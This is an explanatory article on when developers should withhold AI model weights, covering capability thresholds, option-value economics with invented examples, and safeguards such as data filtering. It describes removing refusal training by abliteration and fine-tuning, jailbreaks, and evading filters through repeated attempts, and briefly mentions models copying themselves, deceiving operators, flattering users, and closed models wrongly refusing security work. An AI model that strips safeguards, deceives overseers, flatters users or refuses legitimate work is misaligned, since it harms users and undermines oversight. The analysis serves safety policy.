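# When AI model weights should be withheld: decision criteria and capability thresholds

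## What does it mean to withhold a model's weights?

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, known for AI models that anyone can download, published a policy under which it may withhold some of its most capable future models from public download. It will withhold a model's files if it cannot show a margin of safety against severe harm, but it did not announce the closure of any particular model, according to the Brazilian news report *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (Exame, 2026).

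An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude turns an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers used in those operations. During training, a program runs the model on a great many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Whatever the model has learned is stored in its weights. Training a large model is slow and expensive, but the result is a file that people can copy like any other. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 405 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

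An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models open source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most of them come without the training data or training pipeline, so outsiders can use the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The main alternative is hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights and people send inputs through a website or through an API, an interface for other software. Withholding weights means deciding not to publish them, whether or not the developer offers hosted access.

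### What changes once the weights are public

Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines without any further contact with the developer. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples, such as text in a language that the original training neglected. The 2024 report on open weights from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also describes quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision; pruning, which removes some of them; and merging, which combines several models into one. These methods typically take much less skill, money and computing power than training a new model.

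The same methods can remove safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can change them. A process called abliteration makes a model stop refusing requests, harmful or otherwise. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models, though that count doesn't show how capable the models are or how many people use them. Other safeguards, such as filters on a hosted model's inputs and outputs, are separate from the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that anyone who runs the model themselves can trivially disable these.

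Running a large model costs money. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible, and estimates what the strongest open models of early 2025 required. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $200,000 for the chips alone, even with its weights at reduced precision. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the newer H200 chips, at about $256,000. Renting is often easier, and some much smaller models run on a personal computer, but not everyone can run the largest models. It is unclear whether the expense protects anybody. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model once and publish the altered version, which people with far fewer resources can then download.

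When a developer offers hosted access instead of releasing the weights, requests pass through servers it controls, so it can look for patterns of abuse, limit how much any one customer uses the model, and close accounts. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It told CBS News that it had banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse and had used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

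A developer can do none of this when its model runs on somebody else's computer. It cannot see the requests or close a user's account. If it discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it. It also cannot recall copies of the model. Hugging Face can take a model off its site, but people who already have the file can still share it by other means. The French developer Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central place from which a file can be removed. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no method that gives reliable assurance for a model that others can use, alter and distribute without limit.

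The contrast between hosted models and open weights is less sharp in practice. Users also jailbreak hosted models, using prompts designed to get past the refusals, and some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which can override a hosted model's safeguards too. Licences can forbid harmful uses of open weights, though NTIA thought them hard to enforce, and the largest models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request has some chance of working. Still, a developer that learns of a jailbreak on its own service can deploy a fix for every user at once, and it loses that ability when it publishes the weights.

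Many of the properties that make open weights useful also make them hard to control. Safety researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, and an API does not provide them. Outside auditors can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour. Open models also tend to be cheaper. In the early-2025 prices that Solaiman and colleagues collected, a million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) cost $1.10 from DeepSeek v3 and $15 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its premises without sending its records to anyone. It can adapt the model to its work and keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a hosted model may change without notice. Openness also spreads power over the technology beyond a few firms and countries. Open models can help with security too. When Hugging Face was investigating an attack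 on its servers in 2026, advanced closed models misidentified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to open ones. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open models make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Any rule for withholding weights gives up some of these benefits, so its supporters have to show that the harm it prevents outweighs the loss.

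### Three separate decisions

A developer decides separately whether to train a model, whether to offer hosted access to it, and whether to publish its weights. People speak of "releasing" a model as though these were a single decision, but an argument that is decisive for one may have little relevance to the others.

The risk that a model will be stolen, or will do damage inside the company that built it, is a reason to object to training it. Withholding the weights does not remove that risk, because the model exists either way. The risk that customers will misuse a chatbot concerns hosted access: who may use it, for what, and behind which filters. Publishing the weights raises the further question of what people could do with the model without any filter or monitor.

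Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, show how easily withholding a model's weights can be confused with refusing to release the model at all. They argue that developers must be ready to refuse a release when a model approaches an intolerable level of risk, and the models they discuss, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both have closed weights. For such models, refusing a release means offering no public access. Withholding only the weights gives up less, because the developer can still sell access to the model and customers can still build products on it, though they lose the privacy and control of running it themselves.

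Some developers already decide on hosted access and weight release separately. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Wider access and the API followed, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations and other preparations. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that under DeepSeek's new policy, approval for the company's website or API does not by itself permit release of the weights for download. NTIA also mentions the intermediate option of giving the weights only to vetted researchers, which still withholds them from the general public.

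A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to host, even with filters and monitoring, has no good reason to publish the weights, because any company with enough hardware could then offer hosted access on whatever terms it likes. But a model that is safe enough to host isn't necessarily safe to publish, since its safety may depend on controls that a downloaded copy would lack.

### Capability thresholds

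A developer that intends to publish some models and withhold others needs a way to decide which to withhold. The usual proposal is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a government must act differently. Newman and colleagues describe such thresholds as attempts to define a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible. A usable threshold has four parts: a risk area, a level of ability within it, a test of whether a model has reached that level, and an action that must follow if it has.

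Suppose a developer fears that its next model could let one person with little training break into company networks, which would otherwise take a skilled team. The risk area is cyberattack. The developer defines the level as the ability to start from an ordinary employee's login and gain full control of a mid-sized company's network without expert help. For the test, its engineers build twenty imitation networks, switch off any filters that a downloader would not have, and let the model type commands into the networks. The model has reached the level if it takes over five or more. For the action, the developer commits to withholding the weights of any model that reaches the level and offering hosted access only to customers whose identity it has checked.

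The numbers here are invented, and a real developer would have to defend each of them. A fairly harmless model will exceed the threshold if the imitation networks are easier than real ones, and a dangerous model will stay below it if the engineers are poor at getting the best out of it. The choice of five out of twenty is a judgement about how much success is too much. The promised action matters as much as the rest, since a promise to "consider further measures" commits the developer to very little. The test also measures ability, not harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a tool that finds weaknesses in software helps defenders to repair them and attackers to exploit them. A high score therefore does not show which use will prevail.

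Newman and colleagues recount how Google handled Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025. Google had set a threshold for models that could help significantly with high-impact cyberattacks, enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more, and an early-warning line below it. It reported that the model had passed the early-warning line. It thought a revision of the model might reach the threshold itself within months, and said it was speeding up its protective measures and preparing a response. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but were troubled that Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it, and decided what to do.

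Capability thresholds differ from two other limits that appear in the same policies. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which only indirectly indicates what the model can do. A red line is a level of risk that a policy says must not be reached. Risk depends on a model's abilities, who can access it and what safeguards are in place, so a model can pass a capability threshold without reaching a red line as long as its safeguards hold. There is little agreement on where to set any of these limits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI in the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, found large differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted standards.

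There is more agreement about which dangers to watch. DeepSeek's policy covers four risk areas, and Tse and colleagues adopt red lines in broadly the same ones:

- Cyberattack: finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems in order to break into them or disable them.
- Chemical and biological weapons: helping someone to obtain, make or spread a toxic agent or a pathogen, above all by supplying expertise that the person lacks.
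- Large-scale manipulation: producing persuasive or deceptive material cheaply and in great quantity. A hosted service can add a hidden mark to its output to show that a machine made it, and a person running the weights can leave the mark out.
- Loss of human control: a model acting in ways that the people responsible for it did not intend and cannot stop, for example by copying itself to other computers.

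Other lists are longer. Newman and colleagues recommend thresholds in eight areas, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Even on the shorter list, loss of control doesn't fit well in a rule about weights, because it comes from the model's own behaviour, which may be much the same wherever the model runs. The other dangers come mainly from people misusing a model, and publishing the weights lets more people do so. Tse and colleagues keep a red line for loss of control but leave it out of the risks they say open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release worsens it.

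A developer also has to judge each area separately, because an overall score would not reveal that a model is unusually good at one dangerous task. As Exame pointed out in its account of the DeepSeek policy, this can be true even of a model that trails its rivals in general rankings.

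## How much should it count that a release cannot be undone?

How sure a developer should be before publishing a model's weights depends partly on what happens if it is wrong. It can correct the mistake of withholding a safe model by publishing the weights once it learns that the model is safe, but it cannot recall copies of a dangerous model after release.

OpenAI gave irreversibility as one reason for offering GPT-3 only through an API in 2020, though it also wanted the revenue. In a submission to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) recalled thinking that the API was "inherently safer" than an open release "where access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses appeared. Thinking Machines, a developer that published two open-weight models in 2026, makes the same point in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It adds that a model it holds back today may become less risky as the world changes, and that it could then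 release the weights.

Neither company says how much weight the asymmetry should carry. If it were the only consideration, it would justify withholding every model forever, since any release might turn out badly. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked how to decide whether to build on land that could not be restored afterward.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, worked out the value of delaying a decision that cannot be undone. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could turn into farmland. The owner knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the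 expected value of the farmland (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) with that of the forest. This leaves out the choice to wait, find out what the forest is worth, and clear it only if it is worth little.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the gain from this third choice as a formula. Let D be the future value of developing the land and P the future value of preserving it. An owner who will learn both values before choosing can expect E[max(D, P)], the average of whichever is larger in each case. An owner who has to choose without learning anything can expect only max(E[D], E[P]), the larger of the two averages. Option value is the difference:

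E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The value of what an owner could learn by delaying release is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the new information and choose as before. It is zero if nothing the owner could learn would change the choice. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only if the owner learns something by waiting and can still act on it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory cannot get its money back if prices fall, but it can often wait to see how prices move before building. Dixit and Pindyck therefore count the lost chance to wait as part of the cost of building. Fisher argues that their model and the environmental one are formally equivalent, while the OECD cites later work by Christian Traeger that treats the two option values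 as distinct but related. On either view, a project whose expected benefits exceed its costs may still be worth postponing.

Publishing weights, like clearing the forest, cannot be undone. It is also close to an all-or-nothing choice, which makes the theory easier to apply. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the original result covers all-or-nothing choices and allows for some loss from waiting. Economists have mostly argued about whether the result extends to choices of degree, such as how much of the forest to clear.

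### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model is either safe or dangerous, and p is the probability that it is dangerous. Publishing a safe model yields a benefit of 10, and publishing a dangerous one causes a net harm of 50.

Suppose first that the developer must publish now or never. Publishing has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p, and never publishing has a value of 0. So publishing is the better choice when p is below 1/6, or about 17%.

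Now suppose the developer can wait and find out whether the model is dangerous. Waiting reduces the value of releasing a safe model from 10 to 9, and a dangerous model is never released, which yields 0. The expected value of waiting is therefore 9(1 − p), while the expected value of publishing at once is 10 − 60p. Publishing at once is better only when p is below 1/51, or about 2%.

For a hypothetical model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, publishing at once is worth 4, never publishing is worth 0, and waiting to learn whether it is dangerous is worth 8.1. By Fisher's formula, the option value is 5 and the expected loss from delay is only 0.9. If the chance of danger is 1%, the option value falls to 0.5, which is less than the expected loss from delay of 0.99, so the developer should publish immediately.

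Option value can also favour publication. If the chance of danger is 30%, a developer that has to choose now should withhold the model forever and get nothing. A developer that can wait has a 70% chance of learning that the model is safe and publishing it, so waiting is worth 6.3.

Suppose the developer could recall a dangerous model after it had done only 4 units of harm. Publishing at once would then beat waiting whenever p, the chance that the model is dangerous, was below 20%. Being unable to recall the model lowers that limit to 2%, even though the model, the test and the loss from delay are the same.

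### When waiting is worth less

The 1/51 depends on a perfect test and a cheap delay. The table shows how the limit moves when these assumptions change.

| What the developer faces | Publish at once if p is below |
|---|---|
| It must publish now or never | 1/6 (17%) |
| Waiting costs 1 and reveals the truth | 1/51 (2.0%) |
| Waiting costs 1, but the test misses one dangerous model in five | 1/41 (2.4%) |
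| The same test also fails one safe model in ten | about 1/22 (4.5%) |
| Waiting costs 5 and reveals the truth | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| Waiting costs 10 and reveals the truth | 1/6 (17%) |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 1/6 (17%) |

An imperfect test weakens the case for waiting less than one might expect, because a developer whose test misses some dangerous models still avoids most of the harm. False alarms have a larger effect in this example, because most models near the limit are safe and each false alarm loses the benefit of releasing one. If the chance of danger is above about 45% before the test, a pass doesn't lower it enough to justify publishing.

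The limit rises as delay takes away more of the benefit. If the test is perfect and delay reduces the benefit of 10 by c, the limit is c/(c + 50), which returns to 1/6 when delay eliminates the whole benefit.

The argument for waiting fails if the evidence appears only after release, because the developer then accepts the drawbacks of the delay and learns nothing. This is a serious possibility. OpenAI told NTIA that it can learn only so much in a lab and cannot predict all the ways people will abuse its technology.

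But a developer can learn something from real use without publishing the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft found state-linked hackers abusing GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on hosted services and disrupted their work. Hosted access won't reveal everything people could do with weights they can alter. Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning as a further stage, because it lets customers alter the model while the company controls access. In the example, a hosted trial that exposed only half the dangerous models would put the limit at 1/26, still far below 1/6.

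Another way to learn is to publish a weaker version first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, starting with a small version and publishing the full model when it had not seen significant misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the full model's weights came out 264 days after the announcement. A small model may be harmless because it is small, so its record is only partial evidence about a larger one.

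### Option value, caution and risk aversion

The argument above doesn't require a cautious developer, because it only adds up expected gains and losses, though people often defend waiting by appealing to caution. A risk-averse developer would give the bad outcome extra weight. If it counted the harm of 50 as 100, the now-or-never limit would fall from 1/6 to 1/11, and the limit with a perfect test from 1/51 to 1/101. Fisher treats risk aversion as a separate matter, as do Narain and colleagues. So someone who thinks society should take more risks with AI has not yet answered the option-value argument.

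General caution differs from option value. *The right way to regulate AI*, an economist's column in the Oman Observer, describes the precautionary principle as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. A person can hold that principle without estimating how much a delay would let us learn or what we would lose by waiting. Option value depends on both, and sometimes it favors publishing today. A developer that relies on option value should be able to say what it expects to learn, by when, and which findings would change its decision.

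Delaying a release for testing has option value only if a bad result would stop the release, and this condition is easy to neglect. In July 2026 Thinking Machines published its Inkling model but held back the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that they would follow after testing, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, quoted the company's promise to release them "once that work is complete". The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did, and then released Inkling-Small too. But it had promised to release the weights when testing finished, without making the release conditional on the results.

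The same question arises about Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the weights 11 days after hosted access began, according to Commey, but the dates don't show whether anything it learned in between could have changed its plans.

### Delay can be irreversible too

The example assumes that a developer that waits can publish later to much the same effect, which may not hold. A hospital that needs a model now will build its software around another company's, and it may not switch when the withheld one is released. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), which opposed restrictions on open models, told NTIA that such restrictions would slow innovation and reduce competition. A year of lost innovation or competition may be hard to recover.

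The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy. A government that postpones action avoids spending money it can't get back, but some of the warming in the meantime is also permanent. A proper analysis has to count both.

In the worked example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that users settle elsewhere permanently during the delay. The expected loss from waiting then rises from 1 to 2.8, and the limit rises from 1/51 to about 1/19. But a delay can lose at most the benefit of the release, which is 10, so even if the users were certain to leave permanently, the limit would only return to 1/6. A higher limit would require a larger benefit or a smaller harm.

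There is little evidence on how often users get locked in this way. Commey notes that an open release can establish a technical standard, but he gives this as a reason a developer might release too much, since the developer benefits from the standard while other people bear the harm from misuse. Users can also become locked in to a model that later proves dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a risky technology when it can learn about the risks over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains the intuition that changing course is easier before many industries depend on the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman model adoption rather than publication, but their result suggests that early dependence itself limits later options.

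Withholding can cause other permanent losses. Commey's list includes a security breach at the company that controls access, political capture of that company, and a failure that hits many dependent services at once. He compares four release policies in a mathematical model that also applies a one-time penalty to open release for being irreversible. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% and permanently controlled access in 18.3%. In most of the rest, the best policy was to give selected defenders access first and the public access later. Controlled access was best in 25.8% of combinations when the assumed permanent losses from control were low, and in 12.7% when they were high. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these shares aren't probabilities, but the model does show that release can still come out best when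 its irreversibility is counted against it.

The most ambitious argument against delaying release concerns safety research. Ryan Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. He still thinks the benefits are probably larger, because outside researchers could use the weights to study how to control much more powerful AI systems, and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. The research has to be done before those systems exist, so a delay could permanently reduce its value.

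Greenblatt calls the benefit uncertain and does not advocate these releases. He says the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with far smaller ones. If that is still true, a developer could withhold only its most capable models without hindering safety research much.

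### Does it matter if open models soon become obsolete?

Copies of a model may last forever, but most people stop using it when a better one appears. Permanence might therefore seem unimportant.

This is mostly right for ordinary uses, but a dangerous ability does not decline with age. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can still do so after rival models become better at writing code. The release stops adding harm when defences overtake the ability, or when the same people can get equal help elsewhere, including from a rival's release. If defences improved quickly enough to reduce the total harm in the example from 50 to 20, the limit would rise from 1/51 to 1/21.

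Obsolescence also increases the loss from waiting. If a safe model is useful for only a year, a delay as long as GPT-2's would use up nearly three-quarters of that time. In the example, the loss would be about 7 and the limit about 1/8. Short waits for specific results are therefore much easier to defend than long ones.

### When should the waiting end?

A rule of waiting for more evidence might never permit a release, because there is always another test to run. The option-value argument avoids this problem in theory, because it supports further delay only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous takes the imperfect test from the table, which misses one dangerous model in five and fails one safe model in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.4%. A second round of testing that cost another 1, and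 whose errors were independent of the first round's, would be worthwhile only if that chance were still above about 4.3%, so the developer should publish.

Real developers don't have such numbers, and a developer that never says what would persuade it to release the weights can wait indefinitely. It may also want to wait, since Commey points out that controlled access brings a company subscriptions, usage data and dependent customers whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next, or how uncertainty should affect that decision. It plans to publish a more detailed framework.

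Commey proposes that when a developer decides whether to release a model's weights, it also record what would reopen the decision. His examples include new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards, and a failure to put promised protections in place. Any of these should lead to a review before the next generation of models. The review still needs a default for when the evidence remains unclear, and that default depends on who bears the burden of proof.

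## Should the limit for open weights be stricter than the limit for hosted access?

Tse and colleagues use the same red lines for open weights and hosted access, which makes sense because an attack does the same damage whichever copy of a model the attacker used. But they argue that a less capable model can bring a red line within reach if its developer is going to publish the weights, so it crosses the misuse threshold at a lower level of ability.

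### Why safeguards affect the limit

The expected harm from misuse depends on four things: how many people attempt something harmful (N), how much the model improves each attempt's chance of success compared with the person's other tools (the uplift, u), what share of attempts the safeguards stop (s), and how much harm a success does on average (L). Multiplying them gives the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards:

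N × u × (1 − s) × L

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 95% of them. The model raises the chance of success for the other 50 by two percentage points, so one extra attempt succeeds. If the developer published the weights and no safeguards remained, all 1,000 people would get the help and 20 extra attempts would succeed. To keep the number of extra successes at one, the open model could raise the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. The hosted model can therefore give 20 times the uplift for the same expected harm, other things equal.

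These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the 95%. The justified difference is tenfold if safeguards stop 90% of attempts and a hundredfold if they stop 99%. The percentage also has to be the share of people stopped, not the share of requests blocked. If a filter blocks 95% of requests and each try is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through, and the 20-fold difference shrinks to less than twofold. A developer that uses its filters to justify a looser limit for hosted access therefore also needs to detect repeated attempts and close accounts.

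Refusal training might stop some people even after the weights are published, because not everyone will look for an altered copy. If it stopped 30% of attempts, the difference would be 14-fold. But Thinking Machines concluded that a developer can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open release. It ranks hosted fine-tuning as riskier than ordinary hosted access but less risky than open weights. The next table extends the example to four channels, again with invented percentages.

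| Channel | What the developer still controls | Attempts stopped | Uplift allowed for the same harm (open weights = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Filters, monitoring, accounts, updates | 95% | 20 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Monitoring, some filters, accounts | 80% | 5 |
| Download for approved users | Who receives the weights | 50% | 2 |
| Open weights | Nothing after download | 0% | 1 |

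The figure for approved downloads is especially fragile, because one leaked copy turns a restricted release into an open one.

Tse and colleagues apply similar reasoning without the arithmetic. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and consider a yellow-zone model tolerable only with extra protections. For a hosted model, these include identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of how customers use it, all of which require control of the service. A developer of a yellow-zone model can therefore offer it through an API or give the weights to vetted researchers, but should not yet publish the weights.

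### A margin for later gains

A model can become more capable after release if someone connects it to better software tools, trains it further or lets it work on a problem for longer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can take a model well beyond its advertised abilities, and that researchers don't understand these hidden abilities well in open-weight models.

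Hosted models improve in the same ways, but their developer can test each change and reverse it. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model after any material change to its training, tools or form of release. Once the weights are public, other people make the changes, and the original developer may never hear of them.

An open-weight limit therefore needs a margin for how much more dangerous the model could become after release. Better tools and further training raise the uplift, while cheaper computing mainly raises the number of people who can run the model. If the uplift doubles and attempts triple while the model is still dangerous, annual harm could grow sixfold. A developer that expects this should accept only a sixth of the uplift at release that it would otherwise accept. Better defences or stronger rival models could reduce the margin needed, so the developer has to forecast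 those too.

This question came up soon after AI companies began adopting responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises stronger protections as its models pass capability thresholds. In a 2023 forum exchange, a supporter of these policies wrote that open release would still be fine below the thresholds. A reader asked whether the same thresholds would apply to open and closed models, given that nobody can reverse a release and guardrails on open models don't work. The reader suggested one reason they might, which was that a company whose weights could be stolen should test every model as if it were already public.

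Anthropic's policy at the time partly addressed this. It defined one of its levels by what a model could do immediately or with further training that cost less than 1% of the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be less than $1 million. The reader thought this limit was far from cautious and suggested forecasting the effect of more money and more years. The supporter replied that the thresholds should differ after all, because some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are much scarier in an open model.

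The risk of theft is a reason to make the limits equal by lowering the one for hosted models, but not by raising the one for open weights.

### The case for a single limit

*Beyond the Binary* points out that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. If a jailbreak completely disabled the hosted safeguards in the example for just a tenth of the year, they would stop 85.5% of attempts on average instead of 95%, and the 20-fold difference would fall to about sevenfold. That is a good reason to distrust a very generous limit for hosted models, but it justifies equal limits only if the hosted safeguards stop no more attempts than the protections left in published weights.

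Hosted models may also reach more people. If a popular chatbot attracted 20 times as many harmful attempts as the open version, the extra attempts would cancel out the advantage of its safeguards, and with still more attempts the hosted model would need the stricter limit. Tse and colleagues also think the misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups because of the cost and skill involved. But people planning serious harm can choose which model to use, and they have a reason to prefer one that nobody monitors. The greater reach of hosted models therefore matters more for casual misuse than for planned attacks. Open models may also have many users. *Open Technical Problems* reports more than three million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

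Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA write that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. A bank that runs an open model behind its own filters may be as safe as one that uses a hosted service. Microsoft and NVIDIA also acknowledge that once the weights are public, the provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere. A developer that publishes weights cannot limit them to careful users, so it can learn little about the risk of the whole release from the bank's precautions.

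The best argument for a single limit is that some dangers come from the model's own behaviour, and filters against malicious customers do little about a model that deceives its operators without anyone asking it to. Hosting still has one advantage here, because the developer can withdraw a bad version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

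### Which risks call for a stricter limit?

The case for a stricter limit is strongest for biological and chemical weapons. A single successful attack could be catastrophic, and a hosted service can refuse the relevant advice without inconveniencing most of its customers. Leaving a margin for later gains in capability also matters, because a model that lacks a crucial piece of expertise today may acquire it through further training.

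For cyberattacks, later gains may matter even more, because much of the work is done with software tools, which keep improving. However, hosted safeguards are harder to design, because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from an attacker. If these safeguards stop only half of all attacks, the first argument supports a twofold difference in the limits rather than a 20-fold one.

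To limit large-scale manipulation, a hosted service can label its outputs and watch for mass production, and publishing the weights removes both safeguards. But persuasive messages look much alike, so the service may not stop many attempts anyway. For loss of control, similar limits for open weights and hosted access are reasonable unless evidence appears that publication increases the danger, though the limit for open weights still needs some margin because a release can't be undone.

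### Can any safeguards survive publication?

A safeguard in the weights that people could not easily undo would narrow the gap between the two limits. Researchers have mostly tried to add such protections to finished models. Some train the model to resist harmful changes, and others use "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge.

The results have been disappointing. Inventors of these methods often report that a protected model withstands retraining on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best last several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), according to *Open Technical Problems*. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, attributes part of the confusion to researchers using different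 attacks and measures of success. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, acknowledge the criticisms but think it is far too early to dismiss these methods.

#### Filtering the training data

Stopping a model from learning the material in the first place seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

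A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and more than 90% of the documents passed. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. This check took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

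The researchers tested what the models had learned by asking biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are fairly harmless themselves. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test. In a harder format that kept the models from comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

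The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. That is impressive progress, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips, so it isn't much of an obstacle in itself. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker may have more trouble getting good training material. The data and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data might be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

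Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant scientific summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding a protection that disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic helped, but no combination of protections withstood both retraining and supplied information. This weakness may matter less when the information is easy to find, since the person could read it without the model. It matters more if the model can explain or combine documents that the person could not understand alone.

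Other attempts at filtering have had weaker results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's already small advantage over guessing. The team did not test whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge.

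OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but *Open Technical Problems* reports that the filter was ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says OpenAI found that versions it had retrained for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds. These results suggest that the model stayed below the thresholds because it wasn't capable enough, and that a stronger model with the same filter might cross them.

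O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, such as laboratory findings, but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering is also difficult to use against cyberattacks, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Thinking Machines warns that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what the filter removed.

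#### Removing part of a model before release

A newer method would let a developer keep dangerous knowledge in the hosted model and leave it out of the published one. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small removable module to a model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology, for example, changed mainly or only the virology module, and deleting that module afterwards removed most of what the model had learned about virology.

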